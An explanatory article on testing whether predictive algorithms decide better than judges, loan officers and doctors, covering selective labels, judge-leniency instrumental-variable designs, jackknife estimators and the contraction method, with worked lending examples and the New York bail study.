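# Testing whether an AI decides better than human experts using quasi-random assignment

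## Why is it hard to show that an AI decides better than an expert?

Courts, banks and hospitals often assign cases to staff by rota, shift or queue, so which judge a defendant gets, or which loan officer reviews an application, depends on little more than timing. Economists and statisticians call this quasi-random assignment, and since the late 2010s they have used it to study whether an algorithm would decide better than the judges, lenders and doctors who decide now. In this literature, "AI" means almost anything that turns a case file into a recommendation, from a points score based on a few facts to a large language model.

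Researchers need an indirect method because they often can't just count whose decisions turn out better. Many expert decisions have two possible answers, and only one of them leads to an outcome that anybody can observe. For example, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its current name. The "labels" are the recorded outcomes that researchers use to check predictions, and they exist only for cases that a past decision-maker approved.

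Medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since the 1980s. Estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when disease status is known only for the patients whom doctors picked for a definitive examination. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting acute coronary syndrome (the group of conditions that includes heart attacks) from electrocardiograms, describes the connection between the two problems. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) lists hiring, insurance, welfare services, tax audits and wildlife protection among the other fields where outcomes are known only for some cases.

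### A one-sided comparison

Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, encountered this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. As D'Amour (2025) recalls in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, human loan officers decided each application, and the company kept repayment data for the loans they made. If an officer had made a loan that the AI predicted would default, D'Amour could easily check the prediction against the repayment data. But if the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have made, there was no repayment data to check. That made it hard to tell whether an AI could extend credit to more people without endangering the lender.

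Suppose that a loan officer reviews 1,000 applications and approves 800, of which 112 end in default. An AI reads the same files and would also approve 800, but it would refuse 50 of the officer's borrowers and lend instead to 50 people the officer turned away. Of the 50 borrowers the AI would refuse, 20 defaulted, so removing them lowers the number of defaults from 112 to 92. The 50 people the AI would add never had a loan, so its total could be anywhere from 92, if all of them had repaid, to 142, if all had defaulted. The AI would have had fewer defaults than the officer only if fewer than 20 of these 50 people had defaulted, and the lender's records don't show how many would have.

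Some notation helps here. Let D=1 when the expert approves a case and D=0 when the expert declines it, where "approve" always means the decision after which the outcome becomes visible: release, lend, hire. Let A=1 when the AI would approve and A=0 when it would decline. Let Y*=1 when the case goes badly if approved, and Y*=0 when it goes well. Every case has a Y*, including the declined ones, where nobody gets to see it. Anyone can run the AI on an old file, so a researcher has D and A for all cases but Y* only where D=1. The share of cases that the AI would approve and that would go badly then splits in two:

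P(A=1, Y*=1) = P(A=1, D=1, Y*=1) + P(A=1, D=0, Y*=1)

The records supply the first term, 92 in 1,000 in the example. The second can lie anywhere between zero and P(A=1, D=0), the share of cases that the AI would approve and the expert declined. (Published formulas need care, because authors code the decision differently. D'Amour writes 0 for making the loan and 1 for refusing it.)

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 943 of these hearings, the judge decided without seeing a risk score's recommendation. Judge and score both favoured release without cash bail in 54.1% of these cases, and both favoured cash bail in 15.8%. The score was stricter than the judge in 20.7%, and the outcomes of those cases are on record. In the remaining 9.4% the score was more lenient, and nobody knows how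 those defendants would have behaved if released without cash bail. Most of the disagreements can therefore be checked, but given the records, the score's failure rate could still lie anywhere in a range 9.4 percentage points wide.

### Private information and the usual shortcuts

Experts rarely decide from the recorded data alone. Balachandar and colleagues point out that a doctor notices how much pain a patient is in and how sick the patient looks. These observations may not appear in the data. D'Amour calls such things "intangibles". The more general term is private information, meaning facts that the expert sees and the AI or the researcher does not. Private information makes each of the common methods for dealing with missing outcomes unreliable.

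The simplest approach is to count how often the AI agrees with experts, without measuring outcomes. Utah became the first US state to let an AI take part legally in decisions on renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the department had been impressed by a study of this kind from Doctronic, the company behind the AI. In the study, the AI reached the same diagnosis as the clinician in four out of five remote urgent-care consultations and chose a treatment plan in line with the clinician's in 99%.

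If an AI departs from the experts in 1% of cases, it can add at most one failure per hundred cases of the same kind. Urgent care and renewals are different kinds of cases, so the limit for one may not hold for the other. But high agreement can't show that the AI is better, because an AI that agreed with the experts every time would also repeat their mistakes. In the lending example, the officer and the AI agree on 900 of the 1,000 applications, and agreement is 90% whether the AI's decisions lead to 92 defaults or 142. Every disagreement also counts equally against the AI, whether the expert knew something important that was missing from the file or followed a groundless hunch.

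Even studies that set out to measure outcomes can end up relying on expert opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which covers forecasts for patients after cardiac arrest, applies ordinary accuracy measures to the patients whose outcome is certain and relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened to the rest. This is a reasonable use of doctors' knowledge, but an AI cannot score higher than the doctors on cases where their guesses count as the correct answers.

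Scoring the AI only on approved cases uses real outcomes, but those cases have already passed the expert's screen. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain that lenders who test a scoring model this way overestimate its performance, because accepted applicants looked least risky to begin with and the model will have to judge everyone who applies. They were able to check this against a rare set of small loans that a lender had approved at random. Their results suggest that a lender could raise profits by about 8% by correcting the evaluation and setting its approval rate accordingly, and by much less by correcting the model's training data.

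Balachandar and colleagues' data on breast cancer show how much tested and untested people can differ. Of 54,746 younger British women, 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those received a cancer diagnosis. Published incidence figures put the rate for the whole group at about 2%. These rounded figures imply a rate near 1% among the women without a mammogram, a third of the rate among the tested women. Few fields have such an outside figure for comparison. The gap also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy computed from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

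A more careful researcher adjusts for recorded facts. The idea is to match each declined case with approved cases that look the same on paper and to assume that they would have turned out the same. With X for the recorded facts, the assumption reads:

P(Y*=1 | X, D=0) = P(Y*=1 | X, D=1)

Statisticians describe outcomes that meet this condition as "missing at random". Kozodoi and colleagues note that the condition can hold if a lender always follows the same scorecard and uses nothing else. It fails when staff overrule the scorecard for reasons outside the data. In their example, staff may manually reject an applicant who has a good score but also a County Court Judgment, a British court ruling over an unpaid debt.

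Suppose a loan officer phones 100 applicants with identical files, approves 70, and rejects the 30 who sound evasive. Seven of the 70 default. Adjusting for what is in the files assigns the same 10% default rate to the other 30, which adds three defaults, so an AI that would approve all 100 appears to face ten. If the officer's impressions predict default, the 30 might have produced 15 defaults, for a total of 22. If they don't, ten is about right. The recorded data are the same in either case. Applicants may also use private information when deciding whether to accept a loan, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a default can appear in the data only if the lender approved the loan and the applicant then accepted its terms.

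### Skill and leniency

Showing that an AI decides better also requires a human standard to compare it with, and experts are hard to rank even against each other. They differ in leniency, which is the share of comparable cases they approve, and in skill, which is how well they order cases by risk, regardless of where they set the cut-off. Researchers observe an expert's approval rate, P(D=1), and failure rate, P(D=1, Y*=1), but not the expert's skill or ordering of cases. The failure rate is the share of all cases that the expert approved and that went badly. Dividing it by the approval rate gives the conditional failure rate, P(Y*=1 | D=1), which is the share of approved cases that went badly.

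Now give the loan officer two colleagues, one stricter and one more lenient, and let each of the three receive 1,000 comparable applications.

| Expert | Approved | Failures | Approval rate | Failure rate | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 60 | 60% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Middle | 800 | 112 | 80% | 11.2% | 14% |
| Lenient | 900 | 144 | 90% | 14.4% | 16% |

Three equally skilled experts could produce this table, so having the lowest failure rate on either definition doesn't make the strict expert the best judge of borrowers. Suppose all three rank the 1,000 applications in the same order, from safest to riskiest, with 60 failures among the first 600, 112 among the first 800 and 144 among the first 900. If they approve applications in that order but stop at those three different points, they will produce exactly these figures. The conditional failure rate rises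 along with the others because each further approval comes from a riskier part of the list.

The table is equally consistent with the experts differing in skill. If the middle expert had approved only 600 applications, those approvals might have included 40 failures, which would beat the strict expert, or 80, which would not, but nobody observed that choice. D'Amour observes that human decisions, unlike an algorithm's, cannot be backtested. A lender can run an AI over old files with any cut-off, but cannot have an officer decide last year's applications again as if for the first time.

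### Three meanings of "better"

Results depend on both skill and leniency, so a claim that an AI decides better must state its measure. One measure is fewer failures at the same approval rate. An AI that approved 800 of a comparable 1,000 applications with 95 failures would beat the middle expert on this measure, and Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their method, contraction, for comparisons of this type. Another is more approvals at the same failure rate, say 850 approvals with the middle expert's 112 failures. Both measures hold one quantity fixed, so an AI can't appear more skilled just by being stricter or more lenient. The result may still depend on the level chosen. An AI that is good at spotting very safe borrowers but poor at sorting doubtful ones could do better than the expert at 600 approvals and worse at 900.

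The remaining yardstick is lower total cost under stated weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error, approving a case that goes badly and declining one that would have gone well. If the first costs 1 and the second costs w, the average cost per case is:

P(D=1, Y*=1) + w × P(D=0, Y*=0)

Nobody directly observes the second error, refusing a good applicant. The lender can still compare the three experts, because comparable batches contain about the same number of good applicants, so an expert who approves more of them must be refusing fewer. The strict expert approved 540 good applicants, the middle one 688 and the lenient one 756. If refusing a good applicant costs a quarter as much as a default, the strict expert's decisions cost the least. At two fifths, the middle expert's cost the least, and at one half, the lenient expert's do, by a small margin. The lender can't do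 the same calculation for the AI, because some of the people it would approve have no recorded outcome.

In lending, D'Amour notes, defaults mostly hurt the lender while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicant, so the choice of w determines how much one party's losses count against the other's. All three yardsticks also measure only what happens after an approval, a limitation that Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge in their own framework. Some defendants would get into trouble whatever the judge decided, and refusing to release one of them counts as a correct decision even though it prevents nothing.

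## What does random assignment to lenient and strict experts reveal?

When experts have comparable caseloads, researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes. If a strict and a lenient loan officer see the same mix of applicants, any difference in the number of defaults among their loans must come from applicants whom one approved and the other would have refused. Economists call studies that use this idea leniency, judge or examiner designs.

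Criminologists documented such differences long before anyone used them in this way. Gaudet, Harris and St. John (1933), in *Individual Differences in the Sentencing Tendencies of Judges*, collected 7,442 sentences that six judges in one New Jersey county passed over nine years. The judges sat in rotation, so each should have received a similar mix of crimes and offenders, but the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of offenders and the most lenient 33.6%. The study was prompted by an experiment in which 116 mathematics teachers graded copies of the same geometry paper and gave scores from 28 to 92.

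Gaudet and his co-authors treated the gap as a finding about judges. Economists later saw that it also resembled an experiment on defendants, since chance had given similar people different sentences. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, credit Jeffrey Kling with pioneering work in 2006 that used differences between judges to estimate how the length of a prison term affects later earnings. They count at least 136 studies of this type, on subjects including bankruptcy, foster care, disability benefits and medical diagnosis.

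### From two experts to the marginal case

The strict loan officer in the earlier example approved 600 of 1,000 applications and had 60 defaults. The middle officer approved 800 of a comparable 1,000 and had 112. The middle officer's 200 additional approvals therefore came with 52 additional defaults:

(112 − 60) / (800 − 600) = 52 / 200 = 26%

These 200 are marginal cases, which a lenient expert would approve and a stricter one would decline. The same calculation for the middle and lenient officers gives (144 − 112) / (900 − 800), or 32%. Neither figure appears in any one officer's records. The middle officer's conditional failure rate is only 14%, because it averages the 200 marginal borrowers with 600 safer ones who default at 10%.

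To see what the calculation assumes, let Y=1 when the expert approved a case and it went badly, and Y=0 otherwise, so that Y = D × Y*. Write D(s) and D(m) for the decisions that the strict and the middle officer would each make on the same case. If chance alone decides who gets which case, the difference between their failure rates is:

P(Y=1 | middle) − P(Y=1 | strict) = P(D(m)=1, D(s)=0, Y*=1) − P(D(m)=0, D(s)=1, Y*=1)

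Subtracting the stricter officer's failure rate from the more lenient officer's cancels out the cases on which they agree. This leaves failures among compliers, whom only the more lenient officer would approve, minus failures among defiers, whom only the stricter one would approve. If there are no defiers, the second term is zero, and the difference in approval rates equals the share of compliers. Dividing the difference in failure rates by the difference in approval rates then gives the marginal failure rate, P(Y*=1 | D(m)=1, D(s)=0).

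The derivation needs four assumptions:

- Random assignment: which expert gets a case has nothing to do with its risk or with how any expert would decide it.
- Exclusion: the assigned expert affects the outcome only through the decision studied.
- Monotonicity: a more lenient expert approves every case that a stricter one approves.
- Differing leniency: at least two experts approve different shares of comparable cases.

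Differing leniency is the only condition that is easy to see in the data. Researchers have to argue for the other conditions largely from how the institution works, and a formal rota may not be enough to make assignment random. Lawyers told Gaudet and colleagues that some repeat offenders changed their plea to postpone sentencing and get a different judge.

Econometricians call the assigned officer an instrument, meaning something that shifts a decision without otherwise affecting the outcome. In *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved that, under the four assumptions, such a ratio equals the average effect among people whose treatment depends on the instrument, even when the treatment affects different people differently. They named this the local average treatment effect. One of their examples is the Vietnam-era draft lottery,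 which researchers used to estimate how military service affected earnings. The estimate covers only men whose lottery number decided whether they served, so it leaves out those who would have volunteered anyway.

In lending, the treatment is approval. An applicant who gets no loan can't default on it, so approval changes the recorded failure from zero to Y*. The effect of approving someone is therefore whether that person would default, so a method for estimating causal effects can also recover missing outcomes. The theorem still depends on monotonicity, which Imbens and Angrist themselves thought unlikely to hold when officials screen applicants on several criteria.

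Marginal failure rates can also reveal bias that average rates would hide. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, reasoned that if judges are biased against black defendants, white defendants who only just win release will commit more misconduct than black defendants who only just win release. Using differences in how often judges in Miami and Philadelphia released defendants, they found such bias, and more of it among inexperienced and part-time judges. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, instead estimated the profit on marginal loan applicants. They found bias against immigrant and older applicants with the firm's preferred measure of long-run profit, but not with the short-run measure the firm used to evaluate its examiners.

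### Averaging over many experts

Most studies have dozens or hundreds of experts rather than two. The usual estimate is then a ratio of covariances:

Cov(Y, leniency of the assigned expert) / Cov(D, leniency of the assigned expert)

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) shows that this is a weighted average of the two-expert ratios for every pair of experts. When experts have equal caseloads, each pair's weight is proportional to the square of the difference in leniency. The three loan officers form three pairs.

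| Pair of officers | Difference in approval rate | Marginal failure rate | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and middle | 20 points | 26% | 29% |
| Middle and lenient | 10 points | 32% | 7% |
| Strict and lenient | 30 points | 28% | 64% |

The weighted average is 27.7%. The weights include the square of the difference in leniency because that difference is also the share of compliers, so a pair with twice the share of compliers counts four times as much. Under monotonicity, no group of compliers gets a negative weight.

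Cases that every expert would approve, or that every expert would decline, get no weight. If the three officers rank applications in the same order, all three would approve 600 of every 1,000 and all three would decline 100. The 27.7% therefore applies only to the remaining 300, and the lender learns nothing from it about the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer would decline.

A single average also doesn't show how risk changes as experts approve more cases. If there are many experts at closely spaced levels of leniency, a researcher can plot their failure rates against their approval rates and take the slope at each point, which economists call a marginal treatment effect. In the lending example, the slope rises from 26% to 32%.

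### Measuring an expert's leniency

Researchers can't observe an expert's true leniency, so they estimate it from past decisions. The standard method, two-stage least squares (2SLS), first calculates each expert's approval rate in the sample and then uses it in the covariance ratio. This works well when a few experts each decide many cases, but it becomes unreliable when many experts each decide only a few, because each case's own decision counts towards the estimated leniency of the expert who made it.

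If an officer has only five applications, approving one more raises the officer's measured leniency by 20 percentage points, and the officer may have approved it because the applicant looked unusually safe. Measured leniency then includes some of the selection that random assignment was supposed to remove. With one application per officer, measured leniency is identical to the decision, so 2SLS gives the same estimate as ordinary least squares (OLS), the plain regression of outcomes on decisions.

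Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the size of the problem, which holds when the random errors have the same spread for all cases:

bias of 2SLS ≈ bias of OLS / ((1 − R²) × E[F])

R² is the share of the variation in decisions that assignment to different experts explains, and is usually close to zero. The F statistic compares the differences in approval rates between experts with the differences that chance would produce. Its expected value, E[F], is 1 if all experts are equally lenient and rises as real differences grow. The old advice is to look for an F above 10, partly because 2SLS then has less than about a tenth of the OLS bias.

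Suppose the lender's 3,000 applications had gone to 72 officers instead of three, with 24 officers at each of the three levels of leniency. Each officer would have about 42 applications, E[F] would be about 5, and R² about 0.09. OLS would give 13.7%, the conditional failure rate for all approved loans. That is 14 points below the 27.7% the researcher wants, so 2SLS would be about three points too low, at roughly 25%. Giving the same 72 officers more applications would shrink the error, but adding more officers with 42 applications each would leave it about the same.

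To avoid this bias, researchers measure each expert's leniency from the expert's other cases, which is called a jackknife, or leave-one-out, estimate. When experts are comparable only within an office or a year, researchers must measure leniency relative to that group. An older estimator, JIVE, leaves the case out of the expert's approval rate but subtracts a group average that still includes it. Approving a case then lowers the expert's measured relative leniency, and the bias returns, usually in the opposite direction. The bias is small if there are few controls for offices and years compared with the number of experts, but with many controls it can be as large as the bias of 2SLS.

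Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator, or UJIVE, which Kolesár proposed in 2013. For each case i, it estimates the assigned expert's relative leniency, Lᵢ, from all the cases except i. The estimate is then:

Σ Yᵢ Lᵢ / Σ Dᵢ Lᵢ

where the sums run over all cases. Because case i's own decision plays no part in Lᵢ, UJIVE is approximately unbiased even with many experts and many controls.

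A low F statistic is therefore less worrying for UJIVE than for 2SLS. Chyn and colleagues advise against discarding studies with an F below 10. They simulated 100 judges with 100 defendants each and estimated the effect of the judges' decisions with a jackknife estimator. When the judges barely differed in leniency, confidence intervals from the samples that passed the F test missed the true effect about half the time. Those samples passed because chance made the judges look more different than they were. Screening only for a positive relationship between measured leniency and actual decisions did not cause this distortion.

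### When cases arrive in batches

Leaving out one case is not enough if experts receive cases in groups. Chyn and colleagues illustrate this with 91,282 weekend bail hearings in Miami-Dade County, Florida, where 146 judges took turns and one judge handled everyone who appeared in a given court on a given day. Defendants arrested on the same day may resemble one another, for example because the police were concentrating on one part of the city. The same circumstances can then affect both the decision on one defendant and the judge's other decisions that day, so the researcher has to leave out the whole shift.

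In their data, the choice of estimator made a large difference. With OLS, release before trial was associated with a conviction rate 23 percentage points lower. The estimated reduction was 27 points with 2SLS, 29 with UJIVE leaving out one defendant at a time, and 43 with a jackknife leaving out the entire shift. The order is what the theory predicts, but the 95% confidence interval around the last estimate runs from 3 to 83 points, which includes all the others. A statistical test also rejected the strict forms of exclusion and monotonicity taken together, so the estimate depends on weaker versions of both.

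Standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, should also reflect how cases were assigned. The researcher can treat cases as independent if each goes to an expert separately, but should cluster by shift if a whole shift goes to one judge. Clustering by shift allows for the cases in a shift sharing a single random draw. Many published studies cluster by judge instead, sometimes as a precaution. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues argue that the assignment process never justifies this, because chance decides which judge a case gets, and a judge's cases need not have arrived together.

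### A worked study of patents

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues demonstrate the full procedure by re-analysing a 2020 study by Joan Farre-Mensa, Deepak Hegde and Alexander Ljungqvist, who asked whether winning a first patent makes a startup more inventive. Simply comparing startups that won a patent with those that didn't would be misleading, because startups with better scientists probably file stronger applications and would invent more anyway.

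The US Patent Office sorts applications by technology and sends them to groups of specialist examiners called art units. Units then assign applications to examiners almost at random. Some go by the last digit of the serial number, while others give the next application to the first free examiner. The re-analysis covers 32,514 first-time applications, 65% of which examiners approved. It compares examiners only within the same art unit and year.

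As a check on random assignment, the researchers ran UJIVE with facts that were already fixed when the startup applied in place of the outcome. A patent can't change a startup's past, so these "effects" should be near zero. Seven of the eight were statistically indistinguishable from zero at the 5% level, including the one for earlier rounds of venture capital. The main results for three of the outcomes, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets, were:

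| Effect of a first patent on the chance that the startup... | UJIVE | 2SLS | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| files another application | 17.3 (5.5) | 23.2 (1.6) | 23.4 (0.6) |
| wins another patent | 25.9 (5.0) | 24.0 (1.4) | 22.3 (0.5) |
| has a later patent cited | 18.3 (4.9) | 17.3 (1.4) | 16.4 (0.5) |

About 40% of all the startups filed again, so an effect of 17 points is large, although its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 28 points. For this outcome, the 2SLS estimate is almost identical to the OLS estimate, as expected if using many examiners had reintroduced selection bias. The 2SLS standard error is less than a third of UJIVE's, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues regard that precision as false because the overfitting that biases 2SLS also shrinks its standard errors.

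The estimates alone are weaker evidence of bias than this suggests. In the re-analysis, the 2SLS estimate lies between the OLS and UJIVE estimates for five of the six outcomes, but is higher than both for the (logged) number of later applications. None of the gaps between UJIVE and 2SLS is much larger than UJIVE's standard error. The main reason to prefer UJIVE here is therefore mathematical. All three methods estimate that a first patent has a substantial positive effect.

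A researcher who studies patents, unlike a lender, can observe outcomes for both approved and refused applicants, since a startup that lost its first application can still file another. The estimates in the table are therefore differences between marginal startups' outcomes with and without a patent. To estimate only their outcomes with a patent, the researcher multiplies each outcome by the decision, so that every refused startup counts as zero, and runs UJIVE again. Loan records already have this form because refused applicants have no loan to default on, so the same estimator applied to defaults gives a marginal failure rate.

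Multiplying a background characteristic by the decision likewise shows what kind of cases are marginal. In the patent data, marginal applications looked much like the others, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that the effects probably hold for first-time applicants in general. However, among startups that had also applied in Europe, the European Patent Office approved an estimated 20% of the marginal applications, compared with 37% of all applications. This difference is not statistically significant, but it gives some reason for caution because it suggests that the marginal applications were for weaker inventions, where one would expect examiners to disagree. In Miami, marginal defendants differed much more from defendants overall. Chyn and colleagues estimate that 28% of marginal defendants faced a felony charge, compared with 52% of all defendants, and that 5% faced a charge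 of violence, compared with 21% of all defendants.

### From marginal cases to rival decision-makers

A lender can use a marginal failure rate to decide whether to be more lenient. The middle officer's 200 additional approvals include 52 defaults and 148 good loans, so they are worth making if refusing a good applicant costs more than 52/148, or about 35%, of what a default costs. For the lenient officer's further 100 approvals, the threshold is 32/68, or about 47%. These calculations help the lender choose a cut-off in a ranking of applicants that the officers already share.

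The AI in the earlier example has the same cut-off as the middle officer but ranks applicants differently. Both approve 800 applications, but the AI replaces 50 of the officer's borrowers with 50 others. Because their approval rates are equal, calculating a marginal failure rate would mean dividing by zero. The AI was also not in the rota, so there is no batch of applications in which its approvals became loans and the lender could see which ones failed. The lender can't apply the lenient officer's marginal failure rate of 32% to the 50 new borrowers either, because that rate is an average over 100 people. The AI might pick the safest or the riskiest of them, and it might also pick some applicants whom the lenient officer would refuse.

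Monotonicity is a further difficulty because, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note, it is equivalent to assuming that all experts rank cases in the same order and differ only in their cut-offs, which would make them equally skilled. An AI that approves as many cases as the experts do can have fewer failures only if it ranks the cases differently.

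## How can an algorithm be compared with experts at the same approval rate?

The lender could not score its AI because some of the people the AI would approve never had a loan. It can avoid this problem by starting with the borrowers whom the most lenient officer approved and letting the AI only remove people from that list. Everyone who stays on the list then has a repayment record. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced this method, called contraction. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and presented it as a way to compare people with algorithms without estimating what would have happened in the declined cases.

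### Contraction step by step

The method needs experts with comparable caseloads and an algorithm that predicts the risk of each case. The algorithm must have learned from other cases, since otherwise it might have memorised which of these cases went badly.

1. The researcher picks the most lenient expert. In the lending example, this officer approved 900 of 1,000 applications, and 144 of the borrowers defaulted.
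2. The algorithm ranks the 900 approved applications by predicted risk.
3. The researcher picks a stricter expert for comparison and removes the riskiest applications until the approval rates match. The middle officer approved 800 of 1,000, so the algorithm declines 100 of the 900.
4. The researcher counts the failures that are left and divides by the lenient expert's whole caseload, including the cases that this expert declined.

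Suppose that 50 of the 100 borrowers whom the algorithm removes had defaulted. That leaves 94 failures, a failure rate of 9.4%, against the middle officer's 11.2%. In general, if the lenient expert had N cases and the target approval rate is r, the result is:

failure rate at r = (failures among the rN approved cases with the lowest predicted risk) / N

The middle officer made 100 fewer loans than the lenient officer and had 32 fewer defaults. The algorithm also made 100 fewer loans and had 50 fewer defaults. The researcher can carry on down the list to the strict officer's approval rate. If the next 200 applications include 46 defaults, the full comparison looks like this:

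| Approval rate | Expert at that rate | Expert's failures | Failures after contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Lenient | 144 | 144 |
| 80% | Middle | 112 | 94 |
| 60% | Strict | 60 | 48 |

The first row is a tie by construction, because the algorithm hasn't declined anybody. The researcher can also hold failures fixed instead of approvals. If the 60 riskiest of the 900 applications account for 32 defaults, the algorithm could decline only those 60. It would then approve 840 applications with 112 failures, the same number of failures the middle officer had with 800 approvals.

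Contraction doesn't need monotonicity, because the researcher only has to count the failures in each officer's batch, and those are on record. This works even if the middle officer approved some applicants whom the lenient officer would refuse. The officers must still receive similar applicants, since the comparison would unfairly favor the algorithm if the lenient officer's applicants were safer. Borrowers must also be equally likely to repay whichever officer approves them, which is the exclusion assumption.

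### Whom New York's judges jailed

The same five researchers used this approach to study bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), using data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date if released. This method adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs included the defendant's criminal record and current charge, but not race.

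New York law required judges in bail hearings to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date, so the judges and the algorithm formally had the same task. In their New York results, including the headline figures, the researchers use "crime" to mean a missed court date.

Judges often released people whom the algorithm rated as very risky. The riskiest 1% of defendants had a predicted 62.6% risk of missing a court date, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed a court date. That is about six points below the prediction, so the judges may have known something about the people they released. This group also committed other new crimes at a rate of 62.7%, and murder, rape or robbery at a rate of 4.8%.

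These figures alone don't show that the judges ranked defendants badly. They might have recognised the risk and released the defendants anyway because they set a high bar for jailing anyone. To separate skill from leniency, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges by leniency into five groups, or quintiles. Which judge heard a case depended on who was working in the courtroom at the time. Among cases from the same borough, courthouse, day of the week and year, defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to the judge's leniency.

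If judges ranked defendants by the algorithm's predicted risk, a stricter judge would jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases. The second most lenient quintile of judges could have drawn all its additional jailings from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of those jailings came from that group. The pattern was similar among the stricter quintiles.

So far, this shows only that the judges and the algorithm disagreed. The stricter judges might have had good reasons, not recorded in the data, for jailing people who otherwise looked safe. We can check this using the outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges released. The figures below are all relative to the most lenient quintile.

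| Who chooses the additional people to jail | Increase in jailing rate | Reduction in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, with the same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
| Algorithm, with the same reduction in missed dates | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

The algorithm could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates with less than half as much additional jailing. For every 100 dates missed under the lenient judges, 81 were missed under the stricter judges and about 67 under the algorithm at the same jailing rate, about 17% fewer. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the algorithm only jails people whom lenient judges had released and whose behaviour is on record.

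### Re-ranking every defendant

A court that used the algorithm's ranking for everyone would also release some people whom its judges now jail. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved, so contraction can't measure the results of this policy. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed the missing outcomes, giving each jailed defendant an outcome taken from released defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

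The researchers split the data at random into three parts for training the algorithm, filling in missing outcomes and testing the result. If they had used the same cases for training and for filling in outcomes, a chance pattern in those cases could have affected both the predictions and the outcomes used to check them.

In the published version of the study, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) report that re-ranking defendants in this simulation could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both figures assume that jailed and released defendants who look alike in the data would behave alike. This "missing at random" assumption fails if judges use private information well. The researchers found qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might know, so the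 direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

All categories of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and the court could reduce racial disparities at the same time, although judges may still have had other aims. When the researchers trained the algorithm to predict violent crimes instead of missed court dates, the simulated rate of murder, rape and robbery fell by 57.3% with no additional jailing.

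Kleinberg and colleagues expect courts to use such predictions as advice, which judges might not follow. They don't propose handing the decision to an algorithm, and they offer their figures as a measure of how much decisions could improve.

The researchers repeated the analysis with 151,461 felony defendants arrested in 40 large urban US counties between 1990 and 2009. Judges in most of these states are also supposed to consider public safety, so the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would either miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges again released defendants whose risk was predictably high, and the simulations again suggested large gains. The New York results are therefore unlikely to be specific to that city's courts or its narrow legal standard.

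### A model of the judges that beat the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They ranked defendants by how likely a judge was to release someone with the same recorded characteristics, and simulated releasing them in that order. This "predicted judge" outperformed the real judges by a wide margin, even though their decisions were its only source of information about risk.

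The model of judges' usual practice did better than the judges themselves, even though it had only the file and they also saw the defendant. If judges had departed from their usual practice because they noticed something important, a model that ignored those departures should have done worse. The researchers conclude that the departures were mostly noise, caused for example by a judge's mood or by giving too much weight to a defendant's appearance. Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that a model of a person's judgments can outperform the person, an effect they call judgmental bootstrapping.

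The result shows that whatever the judges knew beyond the file improved their decisions less than the accompanying errors worsened them. The judges may still have had useful private information. A judge might correctly spot a dangerous defendant in one hearing and misread a harmless one in each of the next three, while a model using only the file would miss the first but avoid the three errors. The model also draws on the decisions of many judges, so part of its advantage may come from averaging out their individual quirks.

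### Where contraction can mislead

Contraction can only test an algorithm at approval rates lower than the most lenient expert's. If the most lenient officer approved half of all applications, the lender could not learn from contraction how the algorithm performs at an approval rate of 60%. To find out, the lender would have to estimate outcomes that nobody has seen.

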